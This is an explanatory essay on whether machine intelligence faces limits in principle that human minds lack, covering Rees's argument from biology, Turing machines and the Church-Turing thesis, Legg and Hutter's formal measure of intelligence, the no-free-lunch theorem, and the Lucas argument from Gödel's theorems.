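# Does machine intelligence have theoretical limits that human intelligence lacks? The arguments from computation, physics and evolution

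## The question and the terms it depends on

Machine intelligence is the ability of computers, and of the robots they control, to do what requires intelligence in people. Philosophers, mathematicians and physicists have disagreed for decades about how far it can go. One recurring claim is that machines face a limit in principle that human minds do not. An opposing claim is that biology limits brains, while silicon machines face no comparable limit. People who make the second claim often add that human intelligence is one product of evolution among many, and not the highest intelligence possible.

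Martin Rees, a British cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, made the second claim in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015). He wrote that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of organic brains, that humans may be close to those limits already, and that "no such limits constrain silicon-based computers". He concluded that machine thinking will eventually swamp human thinking, and that machines will understand the world most fully. He allows that the change may take centuries, but considers that an instant compared with the billions of years the Earth has left.

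Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Thinking is a kind of processing, and silicon can do it.
2. The processing power of organic brains has a ceiling.
3. Human brains may be near that ceiling.
4. Silicon computers have no comparable ceiling.
5. More processing gives more intelligence.

Rees asserts the middle three premises. His argument also needs the first and the last, but he does not defend them. He assumes that what computers do counts as thinking when he writes that his conclusion holds "by any definition of 'thinking'", and he infers the depth of the insights machines will reach from the amount of thinking they will do. He qualifies the premise that humans are near their ceiling with a "maybe", but his argument does not need it, because if brains still had a long way to grow, silicon would overtake them later.

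He also made the case in Nautilus' *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (2015), where he added that human brains have changed little since our ancestors lived on the African savannah. Nothing guarantees that such brains match all the key features of reality, he argued, so science may sometime "hit the buffers". This claim is about what humans can understand, so it goes further than a claim about how fast they can think.

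The opposite claim is older, and Turing (1950) replied to it. Results in mathematical logic show that for any computer of a certain kind there are questions it will answer wrongly or never answer. Some people, he wrote, take this to prove "a disability of machines to which the human intellect is not subject". The philosopher J. R. Lucas became the claim's best-known defender. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), he argued that Gödel's theorem, a 1931 result about statements that a system of axioms can neither prove nor disprove, shows that "minds cannot be explained as machines". If he is right, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a human being, even in principle (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*).

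### Intelligence, and why consciousness is a separate matter

Both claims are about intelligence, a word with dozens of definitions. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared many of them and found that intelligence is usually a property of an agent interacting with an environment, that it is related to success at a goal, and that it depends on how well the agent adapts when the goal or environment changes. This report uses their summary as its working definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The definition does not name learning or understanding because an agent would need both to do well in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter admit that no definition is objectively correct, and the debate continues; *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares theirs with several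 rivals.

The definition leaves out what the agent is made of, so it does not settle the dispute in advance. It also leaves out the resources the agent uses. Some researchers want to include these, and define intelligence as the best use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), call that addition "either superfluous, or wrong". On their definition, a machine that needs a power station to do what a person does on three meals a day is as intelligent as the person. The machine's need for power is one of its limits, which can be examined separately.

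The definition also leaves out consciousness, the having of experiences. A system might pursue goals brilliantly without experiencing anything. Turing granted that there is a mystery about consciousness but did not think anyone had to solve it before asking what machines can do. In a later interview with the Greek journalist Ανδριωτάκης, in *Μάρτιν Ρις*, Rees said that intelligence can exist at a very high level without consciousness, which may belong only to beings with biological bodies. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio treat the question of whether machines would be conscious as open. They consider it important because it affects whether people should welcome a future that machines dominate, which is a separate question from whether machines would outthink people.

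The Greek interview also includes a qualification missing from the 2015 essay. Rees expects ever more powerful computers for calculation and data processing, but does not find it obvious that they will deal with the physical world in the way imagined by believers in a "singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals in many environments, his doubt applies to the machines' intelligence itself.

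### The Turing machine and two kinds of limit

Saying what a computer cannot do requires an exact definition of a computer. The standard one is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a paper tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol from a finite list. A scanner reads one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a finite table of rules determines what the scanner writes, which way it moves along the tape and which state comes next. A machine that adds one to a number written as a row of strokes needs only a few rules. It moves right along the strokes to the first blank square, writes another stroke there and stops.

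A Turing machine is idealized in that its tape never runs out. Turing also showed that some of these machines are universal. Given a description of any other Turing machine on its tape, a universal machine will do whatever that machine would have done. Modern computers are universal in this sense until they run out of time or memory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*.

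A limit in principle is something that no amount of time, memory, energy or data would make possible. The usual example is the halting problem: given a description of any Turing machine and its starting tape, say whether it will ever stop. Running the machine gives the answer if it does stop, but a machine that has run for a million years may still stop later. Mathematicians have proved that no single Turing machine gives the right answer in every case. This doesn't rule out solving individual cases, many of which are easy (the machine that adds a stroke plainly stops). Counting also shows that almost all functions from whole numbers to whole numbers have no Turing machine that computes them. Every Turing machine is a finite table of rules, so one can number them all 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many functions to number in this way.

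A limit of resources, by contrast, applies when a task is possible in principle but needs more time, energy, memory or data than anyone can get. For example, the truth-table test determines whether a logical formula is true no matter which of its parts are true. It involves writing out every combination of true and false for the parts and checking each row. A formula with *n* parts has 2ⁿ rows. Ten parts give 1,024 rows, which a person could check by hand in an afternoon. A hundred parts give about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows, and a computer that checked a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years to finish, though finishing is still logically possible. Many formulas can be tested by faster methods, so a limit of resources often applies only to one way of doing a task.

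Better hardware can raise a limit of resources but not a limit in principle. Rees's limits on brains, which concern size and metabolism, are limits of resources, while Lucas claims that machines have a limit in principle. The two claims are therefore less directly opposed than they look, and both could be true. Machines might never be able to do one thing that people can do, yet still far outdo people at nearly everything else.

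### The Church-Turing thesis and its physical version

The proof about the halting problem concerns Turing machines. Extending it to anything else requires a further claim, and two quite different claims have similar names.

The Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Turing proposed independently in the mid-1930s, is that a Turing machine can work out whatever a person can work out by following a mechanical procedure. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a mechanical procedure consists of finitely many exact instructions, yields the result in a finite number of steps, can be carried out by a person with only paper and pencil, and demands no insight or ingenuity. Turing reached the thesis by thinking about human clerks, whose job title was then "computer", and Wittgenstein said of Turing's machines that they "are humans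 who calculate". A clerk can distinguish only a limited number of symbols and take in only a limited number of squares of paper at once, and only a finite number of the clerk's states of mind affect the calculation. A Turing machine can reproduce everything a clerk does within these limits.

Almost all logicians accept the Church-Turing thesis. Several definitions of mechanical calculation that looked very different turned out to cover exactly the same functions, and nobody has found a counterexample. The thesis is not a theorem in the ordinary sense, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal idea, and Turing himself thought that every argument for the thesis was fundamentally an appeal to intuition.

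The Church–Turing thesis concerns only rote work, so it leaves open what people can do when they use insight. It also leaves open what a machine unlike a Turing machine might do. In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) argues that the thesis gives no support to the view that the mind is a computer. He regards that view as an empirical hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

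The physical Church-Turing thesis is the much stronger claim that a computer can simulate any finite physical system, such as a storm or a brain. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, stated it as a principle of physics and required the simulation to be perfect. He pointed out that a Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate the systems of classical physics, because they change continuously while the machine moves in discrete steps. Later versions require only that the simulation can be made as accurate as one likes. Nobody has deduced even this weaker principle from the laws of physics, partly because physicists do not yet have all of those laws. In particular, they cannot yet combine quantum mechanics with general relativity (Quanta Magazine, 2015).

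In *Physical Computability Theses*, Copeland and Shagrir distinguish stronger and weaker versions of the physical thesis. The modest version covers only physical systems that people could use to compute, while the bold version covers the behaviour of physical systems in general. Every computer built so far fits the modest version, but some theoretical designs do not. One is a machine that takes a moment for its first step, half a moment for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in two moments. It could solve the halting problem by running any program to the end, however long. Another design uses the bending of spacetime near a huge rotating black hole to let an observer receive, after a finite wait, the result of a computation that ran for ever. No one has shown that either could be built and would work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists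 the version of the physical thesis that requires any chosen degree of accuracy as an open question.

A computer can simulate a system that is not itself a computer. Programs can simulate rivers and planets, but this does not mean that rivers and planets compute anything. Similarly, the physical thesis could hold for brains, so that a computer could simulate them, even if thinking is not computation.

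### What a limit peculiar to machines has to be

Machines fail at many things, and most of those failures have no bearing on the dispute. For a limit to be peculiar to machines in the sense that matters, three things have to be true of it:

1. It binds every possible machine, and not just one design.
2. It does not bind humans.
3. It touches something that intelligence needs.

A theoretical limit on machine intelligence must apply to every machine, and Turing warned against inferring such limits from the machines people have seen. A person of his day had seen thousands of machines, all of them ugly, single-purpose and repetitive, and concluded that machines had to be like that. Turing traced many of these faults to small storage; until shortly before he wrote, storage for even a thousand digits was rare. The same caution applies to the weaknesses of current AI systems. If more memory, another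 training method or different hardware removes a weakness, it is not a limit of machines in general.

A theorem about machines cannot by itself establish that humans escape the limit. Turing complained that his opponents had asserted this part of their case without proof, and Lucas tried to supply one in a paper eleven years later. A fair comparison must also idealize both sides or neither, because a Turing machine has unlimited memory and never makes errors, while people forget, make mistakes and die.

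Under the working definition, a limit affects something that intelligence needs if it keeps machines from achieving goals in some range of environments where people achieve them. Turing's list of things that machines supposedly could never do includes enjoying strawberries and cream. He thought it would be idiotic to try to build a machine that did, but conceded that the lack might hinder other things, such as friendship with people.

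The same test applies to Rees's argument, with the roles of brains and machines reversed. A limit unique to brains would have to hold for every brain design that biology allows, not apply to silicon, and affect intelligence.

### One brain, or humans with their tools

"Human intelligence" can refer to what one unaided brain does, or to what people do with writing, instruments, libraries and institutions, and the two have different limits. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but most schoolchildren can do it on paper, which removes a limit of memory that concentration could not. Turing wrote in 1948 that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine.

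The limit Rees describes applies to the brain itself. In Nautilus, he marvels that savannah brains came to understand the quantum world and the cosmos, but that took many thousands of brains several centuries, with the help of telescopes, mathematical notation and universities. The argument from Gödel's theorem likewise concerns mathematicians, who have paper and colleagues. Bill Gates made the comparison more carefully when he recently repeated the point about biological limits at the Royal Society. According to Standart's *Бил Гейтс с мрачно предупреждение за света и една идея за спасение*, he said that AI lacks the biological limits of the human brain and will eventually exceed what human cognition has reached without AI's help. The qualification "without AI's help" is needed because computers are human tools too. If human intelligence includes everything people can do with the machines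 they build, then no machine that people can still use and understand will ever surpass it. The claim that machines will overtake humans therefore has to be about brains, or about people whose tools don't include thinking machines.

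## Whether intelligence is a single scale shared by animals, people and machines

People who expect machines to outgrow human intelligence often picture a line, with mice near the bottom, humans a good way up and future machines beyond them. This picture assumes that intelligence is not uniquely human, that it comes in degrees, and that every mind has a place on the same line, so that any two minds are either equally intelligent or one is more intelligent than the other. The first two claims can be true without the third. An octopus and a dog may both be intelligent, and some dogs may be more intelligent than others, even if there is no fact about whether the octopus is more intelligent than the dog. Even if all three claims are true, it doesn't follow that the line continues well past humans.

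### Degree or kind

Charles Darwin made the classic case for continuity in *The Descent of Man* (1871), where he wrote that the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". He thought the difference was large, but argued that intermediate cases can fill even a very wide gap. He considered the gap in mental power between a lamprey and an ape wider than the one between an ape and a human, and countless living animals fall between the lamprey and the ape. He also gave examples, many of them anecdotes, of animals showing faculties that others had reserved for humans, including memory, curiosity, imitation and reason.

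The psychologists Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) rejected this view in *Darwin's mistake*. They accept that human brains evolved from the brains of earlier apes and that animals learn, remember and solve problems, but they deny that any living animal except humans can reason about relations and roles apart from how things look. In one test of this ability, an animal sees a pair of identical shapes, such as two circles, and must choose between two squares and a star paired with a cross. The squares are correct because they match each other, as the circles do. Pigeons and baboons can learn to tell displays of many identical icons from displays of many different ones, but they do worse with fewer icons. Penn and colleagues infer that the animals respond to how varied a display looks and have no concept of sameness. They find a similar gap between humans and other animals in dealing with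 causes, space and other minds.

Much of their case rests on animals failing tests, and later experiments can find animals that pass. Smirnova and colleagues (2015) trained two hooded crows to match identical items, and the crows then matched pairs by their relation without further training. This doesn't settle whether the crows understood the relation, because they could also have passed by matching one uniform-looking pair with another.

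If Penn and colleagues are right, there is a break between humans and all other living animals. A machine could still fall on the human side of it, and there could be minds far beyond it. Such a break would not imply that crossing it made humans able to understand everything.

### General ability in other animals

If a single scale works even within one species, individuals who are good at one mental task should tend to be good at others. People show this pattern. Using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding common sources of variation, psychologists typically attribute 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in people's test scores to a single factor, called *g*.

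*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews the search for *g* in other animals. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Matzel and colleagues (2003), who gave 56 mice five learning tasks that made different demands on their senses, movement and motivation. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and one factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variation. The results for chimpanzees conflict. Herrmann and colleagues (2010) tested 106 and found no general factor, while Hopkins and colleagues (2014) tested 99 and found one that was partly inherited. Burkart and colleagues concluded that the evidence is consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but that researchers still have to show that the statistical factor reflects intelligence. For example, bold or hungry animals might do better at every test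 with a food reward.

A later analysis was less favourable. Poirier and colleagues (2020) pooled 555 correlations between animals' scores on different cognitive tasks and found an average of 0.185, so scores on one task account for only about 3 per cent of the variation in scores on another.

All of these studies compare members of the same species, so they can't place mice and chimpanzees on a single scale. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) compared 62 primate species by counting published reports of behaviour such as tool use, innovation, social learning and deception, correcting for how heavily scientists had studied each species. One factor accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation. This is good evidence for something like a single scale among primates, which have similar hands, eyes and ways of life. They didn't test whether the scale also fits crows or octopuses, whose abilities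 evolved separately.

### A formula for a single scale

Biology has not provided a scale that covers every mind, but mathematicians can define one. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then turn that definition into a formula. At each step, the environment sends an agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, but if the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The agent could be a program or "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard".

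Legg and Hutter limit the total reward that an environment can ever pay to 1, so every agent has an expected score between 0 and 1 in each environment. They include every environment whose probabilities a Turing machine could calculate. These environments can involve chance, and Legg and Hutter know of no evidence that the physical universe is not among them. Because there are infinitely many, they cannot all have the same weight in a total. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats the result as the standard example of a weighted measure of intelligence:

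Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and the sum runs over all permitted environments. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

Legg and Hutter favour simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Almost everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next number is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and an agent that expected 58 would do badly in most situations where people have to make predictions.

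A small example shows how the sum works. Suppose there are only three environments, a guessing game, a maze and a trading game, with complexities of 2, 4 and 8 bits. (Real programs would be much longer.)

| Environment | K | Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Adds to A's total | Adds to B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| Maze | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.056 | 0.0125 |
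| Trading game | 8 | 0.0039 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0035 | 0.0004 |
| Total | | | | | 0.185 | 0.238 |

B ranks higher, although A is far better at both the maze and the trading game, because the guessing game has 64 times the weight of the trading game.

The full measure has the same feature. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text. A courtroom or a chemistry laboratory presumably takes a much longer program to describe, so the abilities that most clearly separate people from squirrels would hardly affect their scores.

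### How far the weights are a choice

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for chess, a program for a chess environment can be one short line. Kolmogorov complexity therefore depends on which universal Turing machine runs the programs, and mathematicians have no agreed way to choose one.

For some purposes the choice of machine hardly matters. Changing it changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, so a program that predicts sequences by favouring simple explanations makes only a limited number of extra mistakes. In Legg and Hutter's formula, however, complexity is an exponent, so a change of six bits multiplies or divides a weight by 64. Suppose another universal machine gave the trading game a complexity of 2 bits and the guessing game 8. A would then score about 0.283 and B about 0.041, putting A well ahead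 although neither agent had changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be arbitrarily extreme. Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to maximize its expected reward across all computable environments. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, but is incomputable, so no computer could run it exactly. For any computable rule of behaviour, however foolish, Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine that gives great weight to an environment where breaking the rule means zero reward for ever. An AIXI that starts from these weights follows the rule unless it expects very little reward from doing so, and while it follows the rule, it can't find out whether breaking it would really end its rewards.

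This affects the measure of intelligence as well as AIXI. With a suitable universal machine, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses a different machine from the one AIXI was built on. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter co-proposed, is "entirely subjective".

Ruling out such a contrived machine on the grounds that nobody would choose it requires a definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter themselves call one of their constructions unnatural. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring that a short program be enough to translate between the chosen machine and some reference machine, but someone would then have to choose the reference machine.

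Legg and Hutter's formula therefore defines a family of scales, one for each universal machine. Each scale ranks all agents in a single order, and the orders differ. But an agent that does at least as well as another in every environment, and better in at least one, ranks higher on every scale, because every weight is positive.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

If every environment has the same weight, no method of learning does better on average than any other. Wolpert (1996) proved this "no-free-lunch" theorem for learning, and Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved a similar one for methods of searching for the best solution to a problem.

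An example of this idea is the task of predicting the third digit of a three-digit binary sequence from the first two. There are eight possible sequences. The rule "repeat the second digit" is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and wrong for the other four. The rule "switch to the other digit" is right only for those four. Every other rule also gets four right, because each opening pair is followed by 0 in one sequence and 1 in another.

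The theorem leaves much open because it depends on the equal weighting. Most possible long sequences have no pattern, and a method that learns well from patterns must offset its successes by failing on these. But the world has patterns, and people seldom need to predict patternless sequences. One learner can therefore beat another on every problem either will ever meet without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also applies to any learner, whatever it is made of, so it restricts brains exactly as much as machines.

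Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, uses this theorem to argue that no intelligence can be completely general. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he said that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. But in the same conversation he said he had no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans "in all domains, including science".

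### Kelly's objection to a single dimension

The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the idea that intelligence is a single scale. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his website The Technium, he compared it to the old ladder of evolution, on which fish rise into reptiles, reptiles into mammals and mammals into humans. Biologists now draw a branching tree, on which bacteria are as highly evolved as people, since every living species has some three billion years of successful ancestors. Kelly argued that if intelligence formed a ladder, it should be possible to rank eight very different animals, among them an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, but that science has no evidence of such an order. He added that a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do. He concluded that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than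 humans" is a meaningless phrase.

The low correlations that Poirier and colleagues found give some support to Kelly's claim that intelligence has many dimensions, but it does not follow that the phrase is meaningless, as he concludes. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses baseball to show why. Playing center field takes running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting. Every major-league center fielder is better than the author at all of these, and so is a better center fielder, however much each skill counts. In the same way, a machine that outdid people in every dimension of intelligence would be smarter than people.

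This way of comparing minds has the drawback that it leaves many pairs unranked, including today's machines and people. If memory for acorns counts as a dimension, for example, humans are not smarter than squirrels, because squirrels remember acorns better. Princeton CITP accepts this drawback and expects machines to pass people gradually, in one dimension after another.

Kelly thinks that no single machine will ever get ahead in every mental ability, because every design involves trade-offs. He expects a mind that does everything to resemble a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none of them very well. The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies that an AI need not be best at everything to outdo people at predicting and changing the world. Human brains also spend effort on things that contribute little to those abilities, such as keeping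 a body alive and winning favour in a group, and a machine could give these up. The post adds that different mental abilities tend to go together in people, which would be hard to explain if being good at one always meant being worse at another. This is evidence against strict trade-offs among human abilities, but it doesn't rule them out in a mind far more able than any human.

### The dispute over "general" intelligence

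LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly about some of these questions in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that people think of themselves as general, "but it's simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, where playing well means exploring a huge tree of possible moves. People lack the speed and memory for this, so cheap computers beat them.

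Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in what it learns. But he said brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, and that such a system can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it more remarkable that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

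LeCun and three co-authors responded at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but argue that it would make little difference if they were, because people have finite time, memory and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

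Arithmetic supports the claim that a system with limited memory can't learn every task. Consider tasks that consist of answering yes or no on the basis of 50 yes-or-no facts. The facts can combine in 2⁵⁰ ways, or about 1.13 × 10¹⁵, and each way of assigning answers to these combinations is a separate task. Specifying any one of these tasks therefore takes up to 2⁵⁰ bits, one for each combination. A memory of 10¹⁵ bits (125 terabytes) has fewer possible states than there are tasks, so no system with only that much memory can learn them all. But this limit applies to a computer with 125 terabytes as much as to a brain.

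The two sides are mostly talking about different limits. Hassabis claims that brains could in principle learn anything computable, given enough memory for the task. LeCun and his colleagues claim that brains have severely limited resources. Both claims could be true, and neither implies a limit that applies only to machines.

Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that fully general intelligence is not feasible. They restate the theorem in terms of energy, arguing that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is a separate argument about resources, since the theorem would hold even if energy were unlimited. They also reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unfeasible because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. But Legg and Hutter were proposing a measure, which can be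 useful even if no system achieves a perfect score.

They propose superhuman adaptable intelligence as a goal in place of general intelligence. A system with it could learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns something new. The proposal still needs a list of the tasks that count, because they include only useful ones and leave others to define "useful". It also assumes that performance far above the human level is possible, which is consistent with denying that human intelligence is general.

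Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego reports that four scholars there, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, argued in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that general intelligence means doing well in many different fields and does not require mastering all of them. No individual person can do every mental task, and no person can control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. By this standard, the four scholars say, today's large language models have general intelligence if individual people do.

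Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that such disputes cannot be settled until someone states which tasks count, how often each comes up, what counts as success and what resources are available. The term "human-level" does not specify these things, because people differ so much in their upbringing, education and tools. Even a precise standard can be fragile. Suppose a system must succeed at 95 per cent of a certain mix of tasks to count as general, and it only just does. If the mix shifts slightly towards tasks it fails, it no longer counts as general, even though the system has not changed.

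### Whether a spectrum leaves room above humans

The evidence from animals gives good reason to believe that intelligence is not all-or-nothing and that animals other than humans have it. A machine can therefore have some intelligence without having the human kind. The evidence also removes one reason for putting humans at the top, which is that intelligence is by definition what humans have, but it does not show where the top is.

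On some scales of ability, the best humans are already at the top. Players of noughts and crosses range from small children who lose nearly every game to adults who have learned to play perfectly, and no machine will ever play better than those adults. Chess players also range from bad to good, but the scale continues past Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. Comparing only human players would not have revealed this difference between the two games. People know that chess can be played better than Carlsen plays it because they have built programs that beat him.

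Kelly uses this gap in the argument when he asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He says that temperature, speed and space are all finite as far as science knows, so intelligence is probably finite too, and its limit may be close to us. But even if intelligence is finite, we can't infer from that where its limit is. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* points out that Kelly offers no positive evidence that the limit is near human intelligence.

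Legg and Hutter's formula can't settle the question either. AIXI gets the maximum score by definition, and people surely score lower under most reasonable choices of weights. But nobody could build AIXI, so there might be nothing anyone could build that scores between people and AIXI. And if human behaviour is computable, Leike and Hutter's proof implies that some universal machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes.

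Performance on particular tasks is better evidence. Computers far outdo unaided people at chess and arithmetic, so humans are not at the maximum in every dimension. A machine that matched people at everything else and kept a computer's skill at arithmetic would rank above them however one weighted the dimensions, because it would be better in one and no worse in the rest. Trade-offs between abilities would not obviously prevent this, since the machine could pass its arithmetic to a separate program. But a person can do the same with a pocket calculator, so although the machine would rank above an unaided person, it might not outdo people with their tools.

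## Whether Gödel's and Turing's theorems limit machines but not people

Lucas believed that people can do something in arithmetic that no machine can. His argument and a later one by the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose start from theorems that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s. Lucas, Penrose and their critics all accept the theorems, but they disagree about whether the theorems limit people too.

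### Formal systems and Gödel's theorems

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules from which theorems follow mechanically. Peano Arithmetic, a standard system for the whole numbers, has an axiom that adding 0 to a number leaves it unchanged, and another that *x* plus the number after *y* is the number after *x* + *y*. These two are enough to prove that 1 + 1 = 2. Since 1 is the number after 0, 1 + 1 is the number after 1 + 0, which is the number after 1, or 2. Every step follows a rule, so a computer can check the proof without understanding it. It can also list all the theorems, one after another for ever, by generating every possible string of symbols and keeping those that are proofs.

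A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An ordinary formal system that is inconsistent proves every statement, including 0 = 1. Suppose it proves both A and not-A. From A, it can derive "A or B" for any statement B. Because it also proves not-A, it can rule out A and conclude B.

Gödel assigned numbers to formulas and proofs, which turns statements about what a system can prove into statements about whole numbers. He then constructed a sentence of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in this system". If the system proved G, it could also confirm by calculation that a proof of G exists, and so prove that G is false. That would make it inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since that is what G states, G is true. This result, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, holds for every consistent formal system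 that includes enough arithmetic, however many axioms it has.

The second theorem follows from the first. The system can itself prove that if it is consistent, then G is true. If a consistent system could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which the first theorem rules out. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. A stronger system often can prove the weaker one consistent, and *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) describes an endless series of such systems. Second-order arithmetic, which can also make general statements about sets of numbers, proves that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, third-order arithmetic proves the same of second-order arithmetic, and so on.

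### Why no program solves the halting problem

Turing's proof also depends on self-reference. Suppose a program called Predictor could always determine whether a given program will stop on a given input. Someone could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Predictor to check whether that program stops when run on its own text. Contrary loops forever if the result is yes and stops if it is no. When Contrary runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what Predictor predicted. Predictor is therefore not always right, so no such program can exist.

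Incompleteness also follows from the fact that no computer can solve the halting problem. If a formal system proved only truths and could settle whether any given program stops, a computer could solve the halting problem by listing the system's theorems until the answer appeared. Every formal system that proves only truths must therefore leave some cases unsettled.

People have no general method for the halting problem either. One can easily write a program that tests the even numbers above 2 in turn and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Knowing whether it stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to do since 1742. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, Dean and Naibo (2024) argue from results like the undecidability of the halting problem that resolving open mathematical questions will remain hard for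 computers for essentially the same reason that it is hard for humans.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas does not claim that people can solve every halting problem. He claims only that, for any machine proposed as a model of the mind, there is one truth that a person can see and the machine cannot produce:

1. A machine that modelled the mind would correspond to a formal system, with its built-in assumptions as axioms and its operations as rules.
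2. This system would be consistent and would include arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, there is a sentence G that the machine cannot produce as true.
4. A human mind can see that G is true.
5. The machine is therefore not a complete model of the mind.
6. The same reasoning works against any machine, so the mind is not a machine.

The argument also covers machines that make random choices. Lucas imagines a machine that chooses between permitted steps by counting the radium atoms that decay in half a minute. Its choices are unpredictable, but everything it can prove still follows from its axioms and rules.

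Lucas points out that giving a machine G as an extra axiom doesn't remove the limit, because the resulting machine has a Gödel sentence of its own. The same is true of a machine with a "Gödelizing operator", which adds one Gödel sentence after another for ever, because the rule for adding them is part of the machine. Mathematicians can continue adding axioms even after infinitely many steps by using transfinite numbers, which count beyond the ordinary ones. *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) describes this process for statements of consistency. But any system that a computer can generate in this way remains incomplete.

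Turing had already replied to arguments of this kind, first that people often give wrong answers themselves, and second that a person who catches out one machine has not triumphed over all machines at once. Lucas answers that he is asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior, so he needs only one difference between them, even if the question that defeats the machine is "niggling, even trivial". This is a fair answer to Turing's second reply. The first is harder to answer, because people who make mistakes may not be able to tell which systems are consistent.

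Lucas also uses "machine" in a narrow sense. He allows that an artificial device might become complex enough to answer its Gödel question correctly. In his view, it would then have a mind and no longer count as a machine, even if people had built it from valves and relays. So his conclusion, even if true, rules out only artificial minds that work entirely by rules of the kind a Turing machine follows.

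### Whether people can see that the Gödel sentence is true

Gödel's proof shows that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true. The machine can prove this conditional too, as Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 in response to an earlier version of the argument. To do better than the machine, a person has to know that the machine's system is consistent.

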